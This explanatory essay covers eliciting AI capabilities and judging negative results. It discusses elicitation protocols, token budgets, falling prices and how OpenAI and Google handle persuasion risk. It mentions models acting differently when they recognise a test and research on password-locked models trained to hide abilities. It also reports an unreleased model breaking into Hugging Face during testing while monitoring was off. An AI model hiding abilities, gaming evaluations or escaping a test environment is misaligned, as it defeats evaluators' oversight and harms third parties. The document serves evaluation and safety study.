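Weak prompts, missing tools, too few attempts and a lack of task-specific training can all hide an ability. A model may also act differently when it recognizes a test.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared the effects of many such additions by converting them into a common unit. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing $C$ reaches a certain score once researchers give it a tool. Without the tool, a model would need a larger amount of training, $C'$, to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is

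$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

For example, researchers taught a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It then beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train. The gain from the tools was therefore more than 20. These are some of the estimates:

| What researchers added | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of the original training |
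|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, less on other tests | None |
| An instruction to think step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None |
| Five tools, including a calculator | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and questions about time | About 0.1% |
| 100 attempts, with a program to pick the best | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% |
| Training on cleaned scientific and technical text | About 5 on technical subjects, over 67 on mathematics | About 10% |

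Davidson and colleagues worked only from other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single estimate. Researchers tend to publish techniques that work, so a technique picked at random would probably help less than the published ones. A technique that improves performance on one test as much as 20 times the training would doesn't make a model as useful overall as 20 times the training would, because the technique may help with only a few kinds of task. A calculator, for example, mostly helps with sums.

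None of these tests measured empathy, humor, fiction or persuasion. The closest evidence for fiction is the experiment in which trained writers preferred human prose at first, but preferred AI prose after the model was fine-tuned.

The 2023 estimates are out of date, but elicitation still makes a large difference. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), more capable models wrote programs, called scaffolds, to guide weaker models through tasks. GPT-5.4-mini did better with a scaffold than without one in all 72 runs. Stronger models had less to gain because they made fewer errors that a scaffold could correct, and a badly chosen scaffold could disrupt what they already did well.

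Giving a model more tokens also reveals abilities. The UK AI Security Institute found that models solved about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at one million would have recorded all of these as failures. Even the tests with larger budgets may have missed some abilities, because the researchers used a single, fairly simple scaffold. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the results as a conservative lower bound.

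The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that performance levels off beyond a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training score higher at any given token budget. An evaluator can strengthen a negative result by raising the budget until scores stop improving. But a model that has never succeeded scores zero at every budget tried, even if it would succeed at a larger one. The evaluator therefore needs easier versions of the task, or partial credit, to see whether performance has leveled off.

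### How evaluators try to rule an ability out

Evaluators of dangerous abilities have thought most about this problem, because they often have to report that a model seems safe. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own, published an example protocol in March 2024. The protocol covered only risks from autonomous systems, but METR (2024) expected the advice on elicitation to be useful for any test of ability. The accompanying guide includes checks on whether results are meaningful and advice on allowing for abilities the tests failed to bring out.

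In its guidance, METR also warns that evaluators can overestimate a model by discounting genuine failures. They may reasonably discount a spurious failure, such as one caused by a broken tool, but they should fix the suspected fault and run the test again instead of assuming the model would have succeeded.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist for the institute's researchers. They set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They then look for gross failures, check that the model is using its tools properly and try prompting techniques until results stop improving. They keep the material used to develop a prompt separate from the material used to score it, since a prompt tuned on the test questions would make the model look better than it is. They report negative results as well as positive ones.

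AISI also relates the effort to the people who might misuse a model, who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing. A model might fail for a lone amateur with a chat window and succeed for a political campaign with programmers and a large budget. For a negative result to be useful, the evaluator therefore needs to state which kind of user it covers.

An evaluator's own effort may be a poor guide to what a model cannot do. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), outsiders may work much harder to bring out an ability than the company does when it assesses the risk, so the company aims to build caution into its tests. It makes an exception for AI research, where it expects no one else to try much harder than it does.

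An evaluator can also check whether a test detects an ability that is known to be present. For *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then checked how well different elicitation techniques could recover it without the password. If a technique misses an ability known to be there, its failure on another model is poor evidence that the other model lacks the ability. The festival could similarly mix a few jokes from past winners into the pile. If the judges reject those too, their rejection of the model's jokes is poor evidence that it can't write good ones.

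If a model still fails a task after an evaluator has found planted abilities, raised the budget until performance leveled off, and worked as hard as the likely users would, the evaluator can conclude that those users are unlikely to get the model to do it. To claim that the model cannot do the task, the evaluator also needs a reason why no setup could work. For example, a program without a body can't hold a patient's hand, but this stops being true when someone connects the program to a robot.

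### How quickly a negative result ages

A negative result can become outdated even if the original test was excellent, because models improve and get cheaper. AISI tests how long a hacking task a model can complete reliably, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did significantly better than the institute's trend predicted. They succeeded at nearly all of its longest tasks, so the tests could no longer measure the models' limits.

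Falling prices matter whenever an evaluator stopped a test because of cost. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. It fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science exam, cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop.

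A price drop can turn a rare success into a likely one. Suppose a model writes a joke good enough for the festival once in 200 attempts, and a comedy club can afford 20 attempts. The club's chance of getting at least one good joke is under 10%. After a 13-fold fall in price, the same money buys 260 attempts, and the chance rises to 73%, even if the jokes have not improved. But Roodman and Bye did not measure prices for humor or any other creative writing, so prices there may fall at a different rate.

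The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. A failure caused by a small budget is therefore likely to go out of date soonest when models have only just begun to succeed at the task with larger budgets.

Six months is a sensible default for a retest. At the average rate, the price would fall by a factor of 3.6 in that time, and at the fastest rate by nearly 9. A year is too long for a result on which anyone relies for safety. Some events should bring the date forward:

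- The developer releases a new version of the model.
- Someone connects the model to a tool that the original test lacked.
- Researchers publish a better prompt, scaffold or training method for similar tasks.
- The price of an attempt falls tenfold.
- Anyone reports a credible success, or a fault in the original test.

Google already uses some triggers of this kind. It reassesses a later version of a model if new abilities or better performance could undermine its reasons for judging the risk acceptable. It may also test more often if progress is too fast for its safety margin. Google reviews the framework at least once a year.

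The festival's result could then read: "On December 5, 2026, this model wrote no joke that our judges accepted, in ten attempts on each of six topics, with one prompt, no web access and no extra training. We will test again by June 5, 2027." If someone later finds that the model can write good jokes with web access, that finding will add to the festival's result without contradicting it.

### Persuasion in company safety rules

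A claim that a model cannot do something can affect whether its developer adds stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Google both have written rules for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need them, but their rules treat persuasion differently.

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four risks, each on a scale from low to critical: hacking; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and a model's ability to act on its own. In April 2025 the company reduced the list to biological and chemical abilities, hacking, and AI's ability to improve itself. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for tracking a risk. It must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

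OpenAI did not say in the announcement which criteria persuasion failed to meet. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

The experiments with debaters and canvassers show that persuasion can be measured. The last criterion is a more likely reason for leaving it out, since most of the measured change in people's views faded within ten months. But a change of mind that lasts only until polling day can still affect an election. Restrictions on customers can reduce this danger even if the company doesn't measure how persuasive a model is, but without regular measurement it may not notice when the restrictions need to be stronger.

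Outsiders disagreed about the change. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, according to Fortune (2025). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was not even among the less established risks OpenAI planned to research.

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, criticized a different change in the new framework, which no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. For persuasion and creative writing, this could matter as much as the list of risks, because further training made models better at both. An evaluator who tests only the ordinary version learns little about what a customer could train it to do.

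In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework, and the April 2026 version keeps it. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe, large-scale harm could reasonably follow. Google calls the threshold exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage.

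It recommends only moderately strict security against theft of such a model because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. The first reason resembles OpenAI's criterion that a risk be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Slow harm can therefore be a reason for lighter precautions without being a reason to stop testing.

To test for manipulation, Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigns participants to a condition without AI or to a model that researchers steer either explicitly or less explicitly. The researchers measure participants' attitudes before assignment and again afterward, when they also observe what participants do. They score both how well manipulation works and how readily the model attempts it. A model that seldom tries to manipulate people might still do it well on request, so a low score for readiness doesn't rule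 out the ability.

OpenAI's rules may change again. On August 18, 2026, the company said it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It decided to do so because Astra, then unreleased, seemed close to the framework's critical level for hacking, and because another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during testing. On September 1, the company was still using the existing framework to classify Astra, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

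### Which mistake costs more

The Hugging Face case shows what can go wrong when a developer wrongly rules out an ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. A company that makes the opposite mistake, and credits a model with a dangerous ability it lacks, pays for safeguards it doesn't need and may delay a useful product. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, adds about 20% to the computing needed.

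An evaluator can compare the two. Let $q$ be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model has the ability. Let $C_{\text{out}}$ be the cost of wrongly ruling it out and $C_{\text{in}}$ the cost of wrongly ruling it in. Assuming that the model has the ability is the cheaper policy on average when $q\,C_{\text{out}}$ is greater than $(1-q)\,C_{\text{in}}$, which means

$$q > \frac{C_{\text{in}}}{C_{\text{in}} + C_{\text{out}}}$$

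If missing a dangerous ability would be 99 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, the company should act once $q$ exceeds 1%. The 5% from the 60 failures is an upper limit on how often the model succeeds in one particular setup. It can't be used as $q$, which must also account for setups that nobody has tried.

Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, applying protections before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. They estimate that a cheap addition can improve a model as much as increasing its training more than fivefold, so a model that falls slightly short in the company's test may pass once a customer has improved it.

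When people would rely on the ability, the worse mistake is instead to conclude wrongly that the model has it. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to notice when a patient's messages suggest suicidal thoughts. If the hospital wrongly concludes that the chatbot can do this, it may miss a patient in danger, whereas the opposite mistake means it keeps paying staff to read the messages. The hospital should therefore demand strong evidence of success, and a few failures are enough reason to wait.

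The same result can therefore justify opposite decisions. Suppose a model persuades donors in some trials but not in others. A safety team should assume that a determined user could make it persuasive. A charity should keep its human canvassers until the model has reliably persuaded the charity's own donors.
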